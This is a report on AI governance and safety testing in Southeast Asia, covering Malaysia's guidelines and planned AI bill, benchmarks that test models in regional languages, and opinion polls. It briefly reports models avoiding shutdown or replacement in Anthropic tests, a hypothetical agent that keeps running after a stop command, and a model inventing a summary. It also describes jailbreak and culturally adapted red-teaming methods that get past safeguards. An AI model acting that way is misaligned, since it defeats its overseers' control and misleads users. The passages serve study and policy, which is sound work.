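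Another law, the Online Safety Act 2025, may shift the meaning of *keselamatan* back towards safety. In the act, called *Akta Keselamatan Dalam Talian* in Malay, the word refers to protecting people. In *Kerajaan Bakal Bentang RUU AI, Fahmi Mahu Teknologi Berkembang Tanpa Jejas Keselamatan*, Haizan (2026) reports that communications minister Fahmi Fadzil described the drafting of that act as the basis for the government's approach to an AI law.

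### The Rukun Negara

The Rukun Negara, or National Principles, is a declaration of five shared values that Malaysia proclaimed in August 1970, the year after deadly racial riots. Fadillah said at the launch of the AI guidelines that people should apply them in line with the Rukun Negara, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia launches national guidlines on AI governance, ethnics*. MOSTI derives AI rules from each of the five values.

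| National principle | What MOSTI derives from it |
|---|---|
| Belief in God | Respect for different religions and no bias based on belief |
| Loyalty to King and Country | Transparency, accountability and national security |
| Supremacy of the Constitution, and Rule of Law | Safety and security, inclusion, and human control of AI |
| Courtesy and Morality | Privacy, dignity and the use of AI for social good |

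The principle of belief in God becomes a rule against religious discrimination, which an atheist could also accept. The principles of the Constitution and the rule of law contribute more to AI safety. They require people to keep control of AI systems to prevent autonomous actions that could violate constitutional rights or lead to "unintended consequences". Human control therefore protects citizens' rights as well as their physical safety.

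MOSTI also ranks the sources of its values, with the Constitution prevailing over the seven AI principles if they conflict. Jaspal Kaur Sadhu Singh, a legal scholar who contributed to the guidelines, had argued for a "constitutional ethic" of this kind. A ranking is useful because a list of national values doesn't resolve conflicts between them, as the Pancasila example showed.

It doesn't resolve all of them in Malaysia either. MOSTI derives both transparency and national security from loyalty to King and Country. If the police bought a facial recognition system, that principle would give them a reason to publish how the system works and a reason to keep it secret. The Constitution would settle the matter only if a court found that one of its articles applied.

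### An Islamic case for human authority

The guidelines include a page on responsible AI from an Islamic perspective. Islam is the religion of the Federation under Malaysia's Constitution, which also protects the practice of other faiths. The page describes humans as *khalifah*, God's stewards on earth, who are responsible for using resources ethically. MOSTI writes that Islam accepts technological progress, but that people must keep authority over AI systems and that AI should enhance human abilities, not replace them. The page also lists autonomous weapons among the moral problems on which Muslims seek guidance.

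Stewardship could give human oversight a firmer basis than ASEAN's risk assessment does. A steward must answer for what they were entrusted with even when harm is unlikely, and cannot pass that responsibility to a machine. MOSTI doesn't draw this conclusion itself.

The page contains little Islamic scholarship, though. It quotes no scripture and cites no jurist or religious ruling. It attributes some views to "Muslim participants" without identifying them, and the acknowledgements include Microsoft, Intel and Salesforce but no religious body. The government had adopted the seven principles two years earlier, and MOSTI concludes that Islamic practice agrees with them, so the religious argument did not change the list.

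The page also does not use *maqasid al-shariah*, the purposes of Islamic law, which traditionally include protecting life, intellect and property. Many Muslim ethicists use them to weigh competing goods. A developer could learn more from these purposes than from a general assurance that Islam supports responsible AI.

### The National AI Office and AI Malaysia

The government planned to open a National AI Office under the Ministry of Digital in November 2024. The International Science Council (2025) lists the office's aims as building AI capability, promoting collaboration between sectors and making Malaysia a key player in ASEAN and beyond, but does not list safety among them. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, nevertheless expected the office to use the AIGE, which he presented as an answer to concerns about ethics and data security (Twentytwo13's *New AI governance and ethics guidelines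 necessary to build cyber trust*).

By October 2026 Gobind was describing a body called AI Malaysia as the source of expertise on the technology's effectiveness and risks. It is unclear from his statements whether it replaces the National AI Office or works alongside it. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) reports that the government is also developing a Malaysia AI Safety Institute under AI Malaysia to carry out research and testing and develop safety standards. This would give Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN in 2025, the kind of national institute that the regional guide recommended as a partner for alignment research.

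The rules are still voluntary. *Governance*, a page on the government's AI portal, lists the AIGE alongside a "voluntary, non-binding" code of ethics from July 2026, which is meant to help organisations apply the seven principles.

### The AI governance bill

Binding rules depend on the AI governance bill, the *RUU Tadbir Urus AI*. In September 2026 Gobind expected to table it by the first quarter of 2027, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). In late November he was still describing what it would contain. Until parliament receives a text, ministers' statements are the best evidence of the bill's contents, but they don't show what any consultation paper proposed.

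The bill is to cover developers and deployers over the whole life of an AI system (The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026)). High-risk systems will face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight (The Star's *Gobind* (2026)). People or organisations will also have to answer for any harm or risk that results from using AI (Astro Awani's *Manusia, organisasi bertanggungjawab urus risiko sistem AI* (2026)). Including risk might let a regulator act before anyone gets hurt.

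Gobind directly addressed loss of control in a budget debate on 28 October, reported in Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. He said the government was aware of the risks of autonomous AI, including "tindakan sistem yang tidak selaras dengan arahan manusia dan mengelak daripada dimatikan" (actions by systems that are not in line with human instructions and that avoid shutdown). He attributed this to findings by Anthropic but didn't say which ones. The company has published tests in which models, placed in invented scenarios, acted to avoid being replaced.

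*Tidak selaras* is very close to "misaligned". It shares a root with *penyelarasan*, the word officials use for coordinating policies, and the same news report uses *menyelaraskan* for coordinating school lessons about AI. Readers are unlikely to confuse the two meanings, because Gobind said what was out of line and with what. An official who needs a Malay phrase for misalignment could start with *tidak selaras*.

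The phrase narrows the idea because it refers to human *instructions*, not intentions. It therefore leaves out cases like the hospital agent in the Thai example, which was following its instructions when it cancelled appointments. The report's opening paragraphs change the meaning again by using *bertentangan dengan* ("contrary to") instead of "not in line with". This suggests open disobedience, which is only one way a system can go wrong.

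Gobind wanted to act on these risks to preserve *kedaulatan negara*, national sovereignty. As with *kiểm soát* in Vietnam's law, this leaves it unclear whether control belongs to a system's users, its operators or the state. He said the bill would focus particularly on impersonation and false information, and he did not describe any duty to make systems accept shutdown. Loss of control is therefore a stated reason for the bill but may not appear in its clauses.

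No reported statement describes separate duties for the makers of general-purpose or frontier models. Those companies would presumably count as developers, but if the bill defines high risk by listing particular uses, as Vietnam's decree does, it could fail to cover the general-purpose models that Gobind was worried about.

The plans for incident reporting are more definite. Gobind told parliament on 24 November that the bill would introduce a reporting mechanism so that the government could study patterns of risk and improve safeguards. His ministry is also working on crisis protocols and mandatory responses for high-risk areas. His examples were AI companions and chatbots on which children might become emotionally dependent. The health and family ministries will help to run the system. Developers of chatbots for children would have to assess risks regularly and filter harmful content, according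 to The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026).

Whether these reports would also reveal a loss of control depends on how the law defines an incident. Suppose an AI agent that schedules cranes at Port Klang keeps running for ten minutes after a stop command, until an engineer cuts off its access. Nobody is hurt and no cargo is lost. If the law defines incidents by the harm they cause, the port would not have to report this one, and the new safety institute might never hear about it.

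## Safety testing of AI models in Southeast Asian languages

While governments in the region drafted rules, researchers tested whether models trained mostly on English behave safely when people write to them in Thai, Malay, Indonesian or Vietnamese. To do this, they had to decide what counts as unsafe in each country, and people in the same country often disagreed.

Researchers outside Southeast Asia had largely neglected safety testing in the region's languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published at the main language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2024. English-only safety papers outnumbered all other safety papers by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. About half of the English-only papers did not name the language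 studied.

The gap also affects people outside the region. Ee and Kraprayoon (2025), in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, argue that a weakness in one language makes a model less safe everywhere, because requests in less common languages can get past its safeguards. For example, someone in another part of the world could use translation software to exploit a gap in Khmer.

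### How the tests work

In a typical test, researchers send a model a fixed list of requests that it should refuse or handle with care, and count the harmful answers. The share of requests that get harmful answers is called the attack success rate. People can judge the answers, but researchers who have thousands to check often use a second language model instead. In red teaming, testers write their own requests to look for failures.

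Reporting an average across languages can also hide poor results in one of them. Yong and colleagues revisited an earlier test of ten languages, in which the open model Vicuna had an average harmlessness score of 69 out of 100 but scored 18 in Bengali. A hospital in Dhaka that looked only at the average would badly underestimate the risk.

The tests described here used models from 2025 or earlier, so the results are better evidence about languages and methods than about the latest products.

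### Everyday bias in nine countries

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised a red-teaming exercise in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The exercise brought 54 specialists from nine Asian countries to Singapore, in fields such as linguistics and sociology. The local partners included ETDA, the agency behind Thailand's AI guidelines. The participants tested SEA-LION, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Cohere's Aya and Meta's Llama 3.1, and each country was assigned three of the four models.

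The organisers started with an American test of social bias, then asked each country's team which kinds of bias mattered most in that country. The table shows four teams' answers, as reported in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025).

| Country | Main concerns | A stereotype the team described |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Social and economic status, geography, religion | Eastern Indonesians are "primitive". |
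| Malaysia | Race and ethnicity, religion, social and economic status | People from Kuala Lumpur are rich. |
| Thailand | National identity, social and economic status, geography | Rural people are less sophisticated. |
| Vietnam | Geography, gender, age | Northerners are stingy. |

The Vietnamese team was worried about prejudice against young people, whereas Western discussions of age bias usually concern older people. A translated Western test could easily miss prejudice against the young.

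Testers behaved like ordinary users and did not try to hack the models. They flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them. The annotators accepted 67.2 per cent of the flagged answers in regional languages and 49.2 per cent of those in English. In 86 per cent of the accepted cases, a single question produced the biased answer.

IMDA takes the difference as a sign that safeguards are weaker in regional languages, though it calls the findings indicative. They are weak evidence of this. The percentages are shares of the answers that testers had flagged, not of all answers, so they partly measure how often annotators agreed with testers. People associated with IMDA also scored the English answers, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language, who may have shared more of the testers' assumptions.

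Some of the accepted cases are debatable. In a Vietnamese conversation, a woman passed over for promotion asked why people might doubt her. The model replied that some people are prejudiced because women often look after the family, and that a lack of female role models may add to the doubt. The exercise counted this as justifying bias, but it could also be read as a fair explanation of other people's bias. In a Thai case, a tester gave a false and insulting meaning for an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it. This is a fault, but it has more to do with agreeing with the user than with prejudice against women.

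The exercise provides better evidence that ordinary questions can bring out local stereotypes, and that only people who know the country can recognise many of them.

### A joint test in ten languages

National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have also worked on this problem. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a first trial in late 2024. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, presents it as a proof of concept. Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, lists the trial's benchmarks, which covered mathematics, reading and general knowledge rather than safety.

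A second joint test, led by Singapore, did cover safety. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The ten included only one of the four languages discussed in earlier sections, Malay. The requests concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules).

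Human annotators found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results were usually slightly worse in other languages than in English, but on privacy the best other language scored about 8 percentage points higher than English for one model and 14 for the other. The models were weakest overall at resisting jailbreaks. In Malay, they sometimes mixed in words from similar languages, or gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions.

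The AI judge often wrongly accepted answers because they began with such warnings. It disagreed with the human annotators in 18.9 per cent of cases in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu, an Indian language. Disagreement exceeded 5 per cent in six languages, and Malay was not one of them. That is reassuring for Malay, but researchers can infer little from it about how well an AI judge would do in Thai or Khmer.

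Two of the language teams also found problems with the definition of a safe answer. One model replied to more than 75 per cent of the Telugu requests in English, and both models gave irrelevant answers. The annotator marked many of the irrelevant answers as harmless, so a model could score well because it had not understood the request. The Canadian institute translated its Cantonese requests for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Because what counts as dangerous depends on the country as well as the language, some of the requests no longer worked as tests of misuse.

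### What a translated test leaves out

A safety test written in California and translated into Indonesian might miss risks that depend on Southeast Asian laws. Suppose a man on the Indonesian island of Batam tells a chatbot that he vapes and asks what to pack for a day trip. Packing a spare e-cigarette is harmless if he is going to Jakarta, but it could get him fined if he is taking the ferry to Singapore, where possessing one is an offence. The test would probably not include this question, and if it did, a judge who applied Californian rules might mark a packing list with an e-cigarette on it as helpful.

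Choi, Lim and Kim (2026), in *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, measured how much difference local details make. They took requests from existing English safety tests and produced two versions of each in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer. One was a direct translation, and the other kept the harmful aim but used local people, places, laws and online platforms. For example, a translated request might concern prejudice against a minority in New York, while the adapted Thai version would concern prejudice against a group in Thailand.

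The researchers tested four fairly small open models on 500 pairs in each language. The table shows the average percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer.

| Language | Direct translation | Local adaptation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 36.0 | 47.8 | +11.8 |
| Korean | 29.1 | 38.2 | +9.1 |
| Khmer | 51.6 | 60.1 | +8.5 |
| Japanese | 25.9 | 33.8 | +7.9 |

The adapted requests drew harmful answers more often than the translated ones in all 16 combinations of language and model. In Khmer, Google's Gemma 3 gave harmful answers to 15.6 per cent of the translated requests and 34.2 per cent of the adapted ones. A developer who used only the translated requests would have judged the model less than half as risky as the adapted requests suggest.

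A likely explanation is that safety training, which is mostly in English, teaches a model to recognise dangerous requests in the forms they take in English-speaking countries. A translated request still mentions the American group, city or law, so it resembles the training examples. The adapted request resembles them less, so the model is more likely to treat it as an ordinary question. Choi and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their results.

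Translation also hid different risks in different countries. In Thai, the largest gap was for false or misleading information, at 20.3 points. In Khmer, the largest gaps were for bias and hate and for security threats, both around 24 points. A single score for "Asian languages" would have hidden these differences. Translation understated the risk in 44 of the 48 combinations of four languages and 12 categories of harm. One exception was illegal activity in Khmer, where the translated requests produced more harm.

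The results for single categories are less certain than the overall pattern. Each category averaged only about 42 requests per language, so small differences could be due to chance. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged all the answers, and the joint test showed that AI judges make mistakes. The adapted requests may also have worked better partly because they were more realistic. GPT-4.1 rated the translated Thai requests 3.1 out of 5 for plausibility and the adapted ones 4.3. But the translated Khmer requests already scored 4.5, and adapting them still raised the rate of harm by 8.5 points, so realism is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

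### Whose standards?

Researchers in the region have also written tests from local material. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) contains 21,640 samples in English and seven regional languages, including Indonesian, Malay, Thai and Vietnamese. The team left out Khmer and Lao because they could not find qualified annotators. The benchmark mainly tests safeguard models, filters that check a user's request before it reaches a chatbot, or the chatbot's answer before it reaches the user.

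On a 100-point scale, the filters scored 5 to 6 points lower in the regional languages than in English. They scored about 36 points lower on requests that required knowledge of local taboos than on general topics, and this drop was just as large when the requests were in English. The filters therefore seem to lack knowledge of Southeast Asian customs as well as skill in the languages.

Part of the 36-point drop may come from the scoring. Scores on this measure tend to be lower when harmful items are rarer, and the set on taboos had more borderline requests, which counted as safe. But the filters also scored about 21 points lower when checking answers, where borderline cases counted as harmful.

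Four annotators voted on whether each item about taboos was harmful. They disagreed more about these items than about general ones. For example, some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others did not. Tasawong and colleagues note that insulting the royal family has legal consequences but that criticism is not illegal in itself. They labelled items without a clear majority "sensitive", then counted sensitive requests as safe and sensitive answers as harmful. A filter with a perfect score would therefore allow a sensitive question about the monarchy but block a sensitive answer.

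*ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026) includes a monarchy category of harm, which covers content that might offend or weaken reverence for the institution. Ukarapol and colleagues published 1,889 of their 1,954 requests and withheld the monarchy category to comply with Thai regulations. Outside researchers therefore cannot check the part of the test where Thai standards are most disputed.

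Ukarapol and colleagues tested 24 models and found that requests specific to Thailand consistently drew more harmful answers than general requests in Thai. Closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet generally did better than open ones. The researchers used two American models, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge which answers broke Thai norms.

Following local law can protect users. Someone in Thailand who posts a chatbot's joke about the king could go to prison, so a warning would help them. But a model that refuses to explain how the law came about, or who has criticised it, puts the state's preferences ahead of the user's interests. A benchmark that scores refusing to write the joke and refusing to explain the law both as "safe" does not measure this difference.

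### Regional models and inherited values

A country could try to settle the question of standards by building its own model. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, counted 35 language models made for Southeast Asia between 2020 and 2024. Most of their developers had fine-tuned a foreign model, which means training it further on a smaller set of local data. Training from scratch gives developers more control but requires far more computing power and text.

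| Model | Developer | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | AI Singapore | First version from scratch; later versions include some based on Llama, Gemma and Qwen |
| PhoGPT | VinAI, Vietnam | From scratch, on Vietnamese text |
| MaLLaM | Mesolitica, Malaysia | From scratch, on Malaysian sources |
| Typhoon 2 and 2.1 | SCB 10X, Thailand | Llama and Gemma |

The Carnegie Endowment argues that a fine-tuned model keeps much of the outlook of its original training data. Developers who want to avoid Western assumptions may therefore start with a model that already contains them. In 2024, a quarter of the new regional models used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Carnegie raises the concern that these models could express views filtered to suit the Chinese government, but does not report this as a finding.

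Training from scratch does not fully solve the problem. Only 13 per cent of the first SEA-LION's training data was in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 64 per cent in English, although it still used far more regional text than Llama 2. Local text can also contain imported ideas. The Malay word *kedaulatan*, which officials use for national sovereignty, comes from *daulat*, an older term for a ruler's mystical authority. A model that learns the word mainly as a translation of "sovereignty" may miss that history, even if its Malay is fluent.

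Inherited values are hard to detect in the safety results. Ukarapol and colleagues compared several foreign models with versions tuned for Thai or Southeast Asian languages and found that some became safer and others less safe. SeaLLMs, from Alibaba's research arm, was one of the safest open models, and the researchers suggest that the quality of its training data mattered. Typhoon may have had an advantage because about a fifth of the test requests came from data that its developers had used for safety training. The 24 models tested did not include ThaiLLM, one of the case studies in ASEAN's 2025 guide.

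Regional training did help in one SEA-SafeguardBench experiment. When Tasawong and colleagues told SEA-LION to consider a country's norms, its score on regional-language requests about taboos rose by 7.3 points. The same instruction slightly lowered the scores of Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o. Such an instruction seems to work better if the model has already learned something about those norms.

### Adding a local filter

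A developer can also keep a foreign model and add a local filter. Typhoon's developers have a Thai filter called Typhoon2-Safety. The most ambitious regional project is SEA-Guard, a family of filters for eight languages (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026). On SEA-SafeguardBench, its largest version scored 79.5 for checking requests and 75.2 for checking answers, compared with 75.1 and 55.2 for Google's ShieldGemma.

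SEA-Guard's training data contains about 870,000 examples per language. Language models generated the examples and labelled them as safe, sensitive or harmful. Native speakers then checked a sample of 3,200 and rated about 80 per cent as high quality and 8 per cent as low quality. The filter therefore learns about Thai or Indonesian norms largely from other AI models, including Llama and Gemma. Using models to produce the data makes a large dataset affordable, but it may bring back the foreign assumptions that the project was meant to correct.

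Ukarapol and colleagues built a smaller filter to make Thai testing cheaper. Its judgements matched the labels in its test data 84.4 per cent of the time. But 79.5 per cent of the answers in the whole dataset were labelled safe, so a program that called every answer safe would have been right about 80 per cent of the time while missing every unsafe one.

### Is this alignment research?

The SEA-Guard paper describes culturally aware safeguards as "crucial for AI alignment". This is reasonable under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of alignment, which covers the values of a particular community. One of the paper's examples is a chatbot that accepts a user's assumption that all Indonesians are Muslim. The chatbot does what the user asked but fails millions of Indonesian Christians, Hindus and Buddhists.

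Indonesia's draft policies appeal to Pancasila and Malaysia's guidelines to the Rukun Negara, but neither explains how to check whether a model respects those values. Benchmarks offer a way to check, because their makers have to write down specific cases, ask local people about them and publish how often those people disagree. Officials deciding what "national values" should mean for a chatbot could learn more from these disagreements than from another list of principles.

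The tests cover only part of alignment, though. They measure whether a model gives an acceptable answer, usually to a single request. None of the 12 categories used by Choi and colleagues, the 17 types of harm in ThaiSafetyBench or the five categories in the joint test covers a system that resists correction, hides what it is doing or cheats on a task. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could have invented its summary of a missing article without lowering its score on any of these tests. Filters also don't change a model's goals. A very capable system could follow Thai etiquette perfectly and still ignore an order to stop.

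Jailbreaking tests come closest to testing control, because they check whether a model follows its instructions when a user tries to override them. Vij and colleagues tested two models and found that only about half of the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one of them. This serious weakness could matter for frontier risk if a model that refuses to help with a weapon in English helps in another language. But because the danger in these tests comes from a hostile user, they do not show what a model would do if its own goals conflicted with its operator's.

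Southeast Asian researchers followed their field in using "alignment" in this narrower sense. In their survey of the international literature, Yong and colleagues use "LLM alignment" for papers that combine several safety topics or deal with training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. They have no separate category for loss of control.

Singapore's next red-teaming exercise moved further from alignment and towards AI security, though it kept "AI Safety" in its name. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI applications leaked data. This testing is useful because, as GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports, protections that work in English do not always work in regional languages.

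Researchers could use the same expertise to test whether people can stop an AI agent. They could give the agent a routine office task in Indonesian, tell it to stop halfway through and record whether it does. They could then repeat the test with a polite employee's indirect phrasing, such as "perhaps that is enough for today". A model that obeys a blunt "stop" in English might treat the Indonesian sentence as a comment and keep working. Native speakers would need to write the test, which would measure both the model's cultural understanding and users' ability to stop it.

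## AI risk in the press, opinion surveys and local safety groups

Opinion polls give a confusing picture of how Southeast Asians feel about AI. In one recent survey, 14 per cent of Indonesians were more excited than concerned, and in another, 76 per cent were excited. Pollsters also tend to ask more about jobs, personal data and AI products than about whether people could lose control of a machine, so people may have worries that the polls don't record.

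### Opinion in 2021

The broadest survey of the region predates ChatGPT. In 2021 the American polling company Gallup questioned 125,000 people in 121 countries for the World Risk Poll, funded by the British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. Gallup described AI to them as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own" and asked whether it would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia* (Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Cambridge, analyses the region's answers.

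Across Southeast Asia, 33 per cent of respondents expected AI mostly to help, 27 per cent expected it mostly to harm, and the rest chose neither or gave no opinion. Worldwide, 39 per cent expected it mostly to help. Within the region, that share was highest in Vietnam (50 per cent), Thailand (49) and Singapore (48). In Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia, more people expected harm than help.

Expectations of AI varied more with education than with age or sex. Among Southeast Asians with a university-level education, 53 per cent expected AI to help, compared with 26 per cent of those who had only been to primary school. Thirty-six per cent of men expected it to help, compared with 30 per cent of women. This gap was 17 points in Cambodia and negligible in Thailand.

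Gallup's description of AI is unusually close to what safety researchers worry about, because it mentions machines that make their own decisions. But "harm" could mean anything from job losses to killer robots, so the 27 per cent who gave that answer may not all fear a loss of control.

The poll has clearer evidence about worry over personal data. In Southeast Asia, 43 per cent were "very worried" that someone could steal their personal information online, about twice the world figure. Of these people, 34 per cent were hopeful about AI, compared with 43 per cent of those who weren't worried. Roupakia and colleagues suggest that worry about data may reflect a deeper discomfort with how AI is governed, but a general distrust of technology could also explain both answers.

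### Four surveys of Indonesia

Findings about Indonesian views of AI depend heavily on the survey. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a 25-country survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling institute. Indonesia was the only Southeast Asian country included, and interviewers there questioned people face to face. Ipsos, a market research company, surveys people online and published *AI Monitor 2026* (2026). Marketing-Interactive's *Survey* reports that the polling company YouGov put a question to 1,004 Indonesians. The question appears in YouGov's *APAC generative AI report 2025* (2025), and VOI reported the answers.

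| Survey | What it asked Indonesians | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll, 2021 | Will AI mostly help or mostly harm people in this country in the next 20 years? | More expected harm than help |
| YouGov, December 2024 to January 2025 | Are you positive or cautious about AI playing a bigger part in everyday life in the coming decade? | 36% positive, 34% cautious |
| Pew, January to April 2025 | How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | 14% more excited, 32% more concerned, 49% both equally |
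| Ipsos, 2026 | Do products and services using AI make you excited? | 76% excited |

The results differ partly because the surveys sample different people. In Pew's survey, 43 per cent of Indonesians had heard or read nothing about AI, and only 18 per cent had heard a lot, a figure that fell to 7 per cent among those aged 50 and over. People who have never heard of AI are unlikely to belong to an online panel, so online surveys over-represent people who already use the technology.

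That can't be the whole explanation, though. About 54 per cent of Indonesian adults had heard at least a little about AI. If 76 per cent of them were excited, as in Ipsos's sample, and nobody else was, then 41 per cent of all adults would be excited, but Pew found 14 per cent.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the answer options. Pew asked people whether they were more excited or more concerned and let them answer "equally", which half of them did. Ipsos asks about each feeling separately, so a person can report both. In Thailand, 77 per cent of Ipsos's respondents were excited and 61 per cent were nervous, so at least 38 per cent were both. A newspaper that printed only the first figure would give the impression that Thais are not worried about AI.

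Small samples add to the uncertainty. In a press release for Malaysia, Ipsos (2026) calls its 500 respondents representative, although its global report includes a caveat about such samples. Even a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of more than four percentage points, and an online panel isn't random.

In-person and online surveys both found that most Indonesians trust their government to regulate AI. Pew's in-person survey found that 74 per cent trusted their own country to do so effectively. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of an annual report on AI, gives online survey figures of 76 per cent in Indonesia and 81 per cent in Singapore, against a global average of 54 per cent. In Malaysia the figure was 73 per cent in 2025, according to Malay Mail (2025). Indonesians interviewed in person may have wanted to please the interviewer, but online respondents gave much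 the same answer.

Indonesian voters who trust the ministry to handle AI are unlikely to check whether its regulation lets anyone stop an AI system. Their trust also gives the government room to impose unpopular requirements on companies, if it wants to.

### Worries about work

Gallup International, a separate organisation from Gallup, asked people in 61 countries in late 2025 whether they were worried about AI replacing their own job. The Star's *South-East Asians are very worried about AI* (2026) gives net scores, meaning the percentage who were worried minus the percentage who weren't. The world score was -9 and Southeast Asia's was +27. The Philippines scored +61, Indonesia +36, Malaysia +9 and Thailand +2.

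The order was different in Ipsos's 2025 survey, in which 63 per cent of Malaysians thought AI could replace their current job. Only Indonesia and Thailand, which was near the bottom of the other list, had higher figures.

The results probably differ because the two companies measured different things. Ipsos normally asks people how likely they think AI is to replace their job, which Malay Mail reported as a "fear", while Gallup International asked about worry. A Thai shop assistant who plans to open a noodle stall, for example, may expect AI to replace their job without worrying much about it. Gallup International's net scores for Malaysia and Thailand also differ by only seven points, which could easily be chance with about 1,000 people surveyed in each country.

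Milieu Insight, a research company, surveyed 500 workers in each of six countries, including Vietnam. According to Thailand4's *Milieu Insight Study Reveals SEA Workers Fear AI Over-Dependence* (2026), 53 per cent were concerned about depending too much on AI, 40 per cent about privacy and 34 per cent about job loss. Over-dependence was the most common concern in all six countries.

Of the ordinary workplace worries, this one is closest to the concern about human oversight. A loan officer who depends on a model may start approving its decisions without checking them. Some respondents may only have meant that they were forgetting how to write a report by themselves, but losing that skill also makes it harder to check a machine's work.

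### What translation does to a question

Translating a questionnaire raises the same problems as translating a law, but a questionnaire has less room to explain its terms. The Thai word ตื่นเต้น (*tuenten*) is a natural translation of "excited", but it also describes feeling nervous before an exam. If a Thai survey used it, some people who were nervous about AI would have agreed that AI excited them, and the pollster would have counted them as enthusiasts. The Indonesian *mengatur* means "to regulate", but also "to arrange" or "to manage". Someone who trusts the Indonesian government to *mengatur* AI may expect it to run its own systems well, not to inspect companies.

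The choice of languages also affects who can answer a survey. The 2026 edition of *The State of Southeast Asia*, an annual survey by ISEAS, a Singapore research institute, was available in seven languages, including Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese but not Malay (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026). It reports the answers of 2,008 officials, academics, business people and others who might influence policy. Leaving out Malay probably matters little for this group, since most educated Malaysians read English, but in a survey of the general public it would exclude many Malaysians.

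Open-ended questions avoid some of these difficulties. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* describes interviews with 80,508 users of its Claude models in 70 languages. An AI interviewer asked what they wanted and didn't want from AI, then followed up on their answers, so nobody had to choose between "excited" and "concerned". But everyone in the study already used Claude, so it has the same weakness as an online panel, to a greater degree.

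### Fear of losing control

People in Southeast Asia may worry more about losing control of AI than the region's policy documents suggest. In 2026 Public First, a British research firm, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Indonesia, Singapore and Vietnam. GZERO Media (2026) reports that loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common concerns, along with job losses and misuse. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

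The report has no separate figures on this fear for the three Southeast Asian countries, so Americans or Germans could account for most of it. Vietnam had the second-highest net share of people who thought AI would make society better, behind Nigeria. That doesn't show whether people there share the fear, because someone can expect AI to improve hospitals and still want to be able to switch it off.

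Neither the World Risk Poll's question about AI nor Pew's mentions extinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, and American pollsters later asked people whether they agreed with it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023, compared with about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Pollsters in Jakarta or Hanoi could use the same statement, but would first have to translate it.

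### Extinction, control and superintelligence in translation

"Extinction" is much easier to translate than "existential risk". The table gives the plainest literal translations a journalist might use, not wording taken from newspapers.

| English | Indonesian | Malay | Vietnamese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | *kepunahan manusia* | *kepupusan manusia* | *sự tuyệt chủng của loài người* | การสูญพันธุ์ของมนุษย์ |
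| Loss of control | *hilang kendali* | *hilang kawalan* | *mất kiểm soát* | สูญเสียการควบคุม |
| Superintelligence | *kecerdasan super* | *kecerdasan super* | *siêu trí tuệ* | ปัญญาเหนือมนุษย์ ("intelligence above humans") |

All four languages have an everyday word for extinction, which readers know from stories about rhinos and tigers. The 2023 statement doesn't specify whose extinction, so in Indonesian, *risiko kepunahan akibat AI* ("the risk of extinction due to AI") could be misread as a claim that data centres threaten wildlife. A careful translator would add *manusia* ("human").

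The statement's first word is "Mitigating", and Indonesians know *mitigasi* from disaster planning, where it means preparing for earthquakes and floods that nobody can prevent. A literal translation might suggest that AI disasters, like natural ones, can't be prevented and that people can only limit the damage.

"Loss of control" has a different problem. Indonesian newspapers use *hilang kendali*, and Malaysian ones *hilang kawalan*, for cars that skid off the road. The image is vivid, but a skidding car has no goal, and safety researchers are at least as worried about systems that competently pursue the wrong one.

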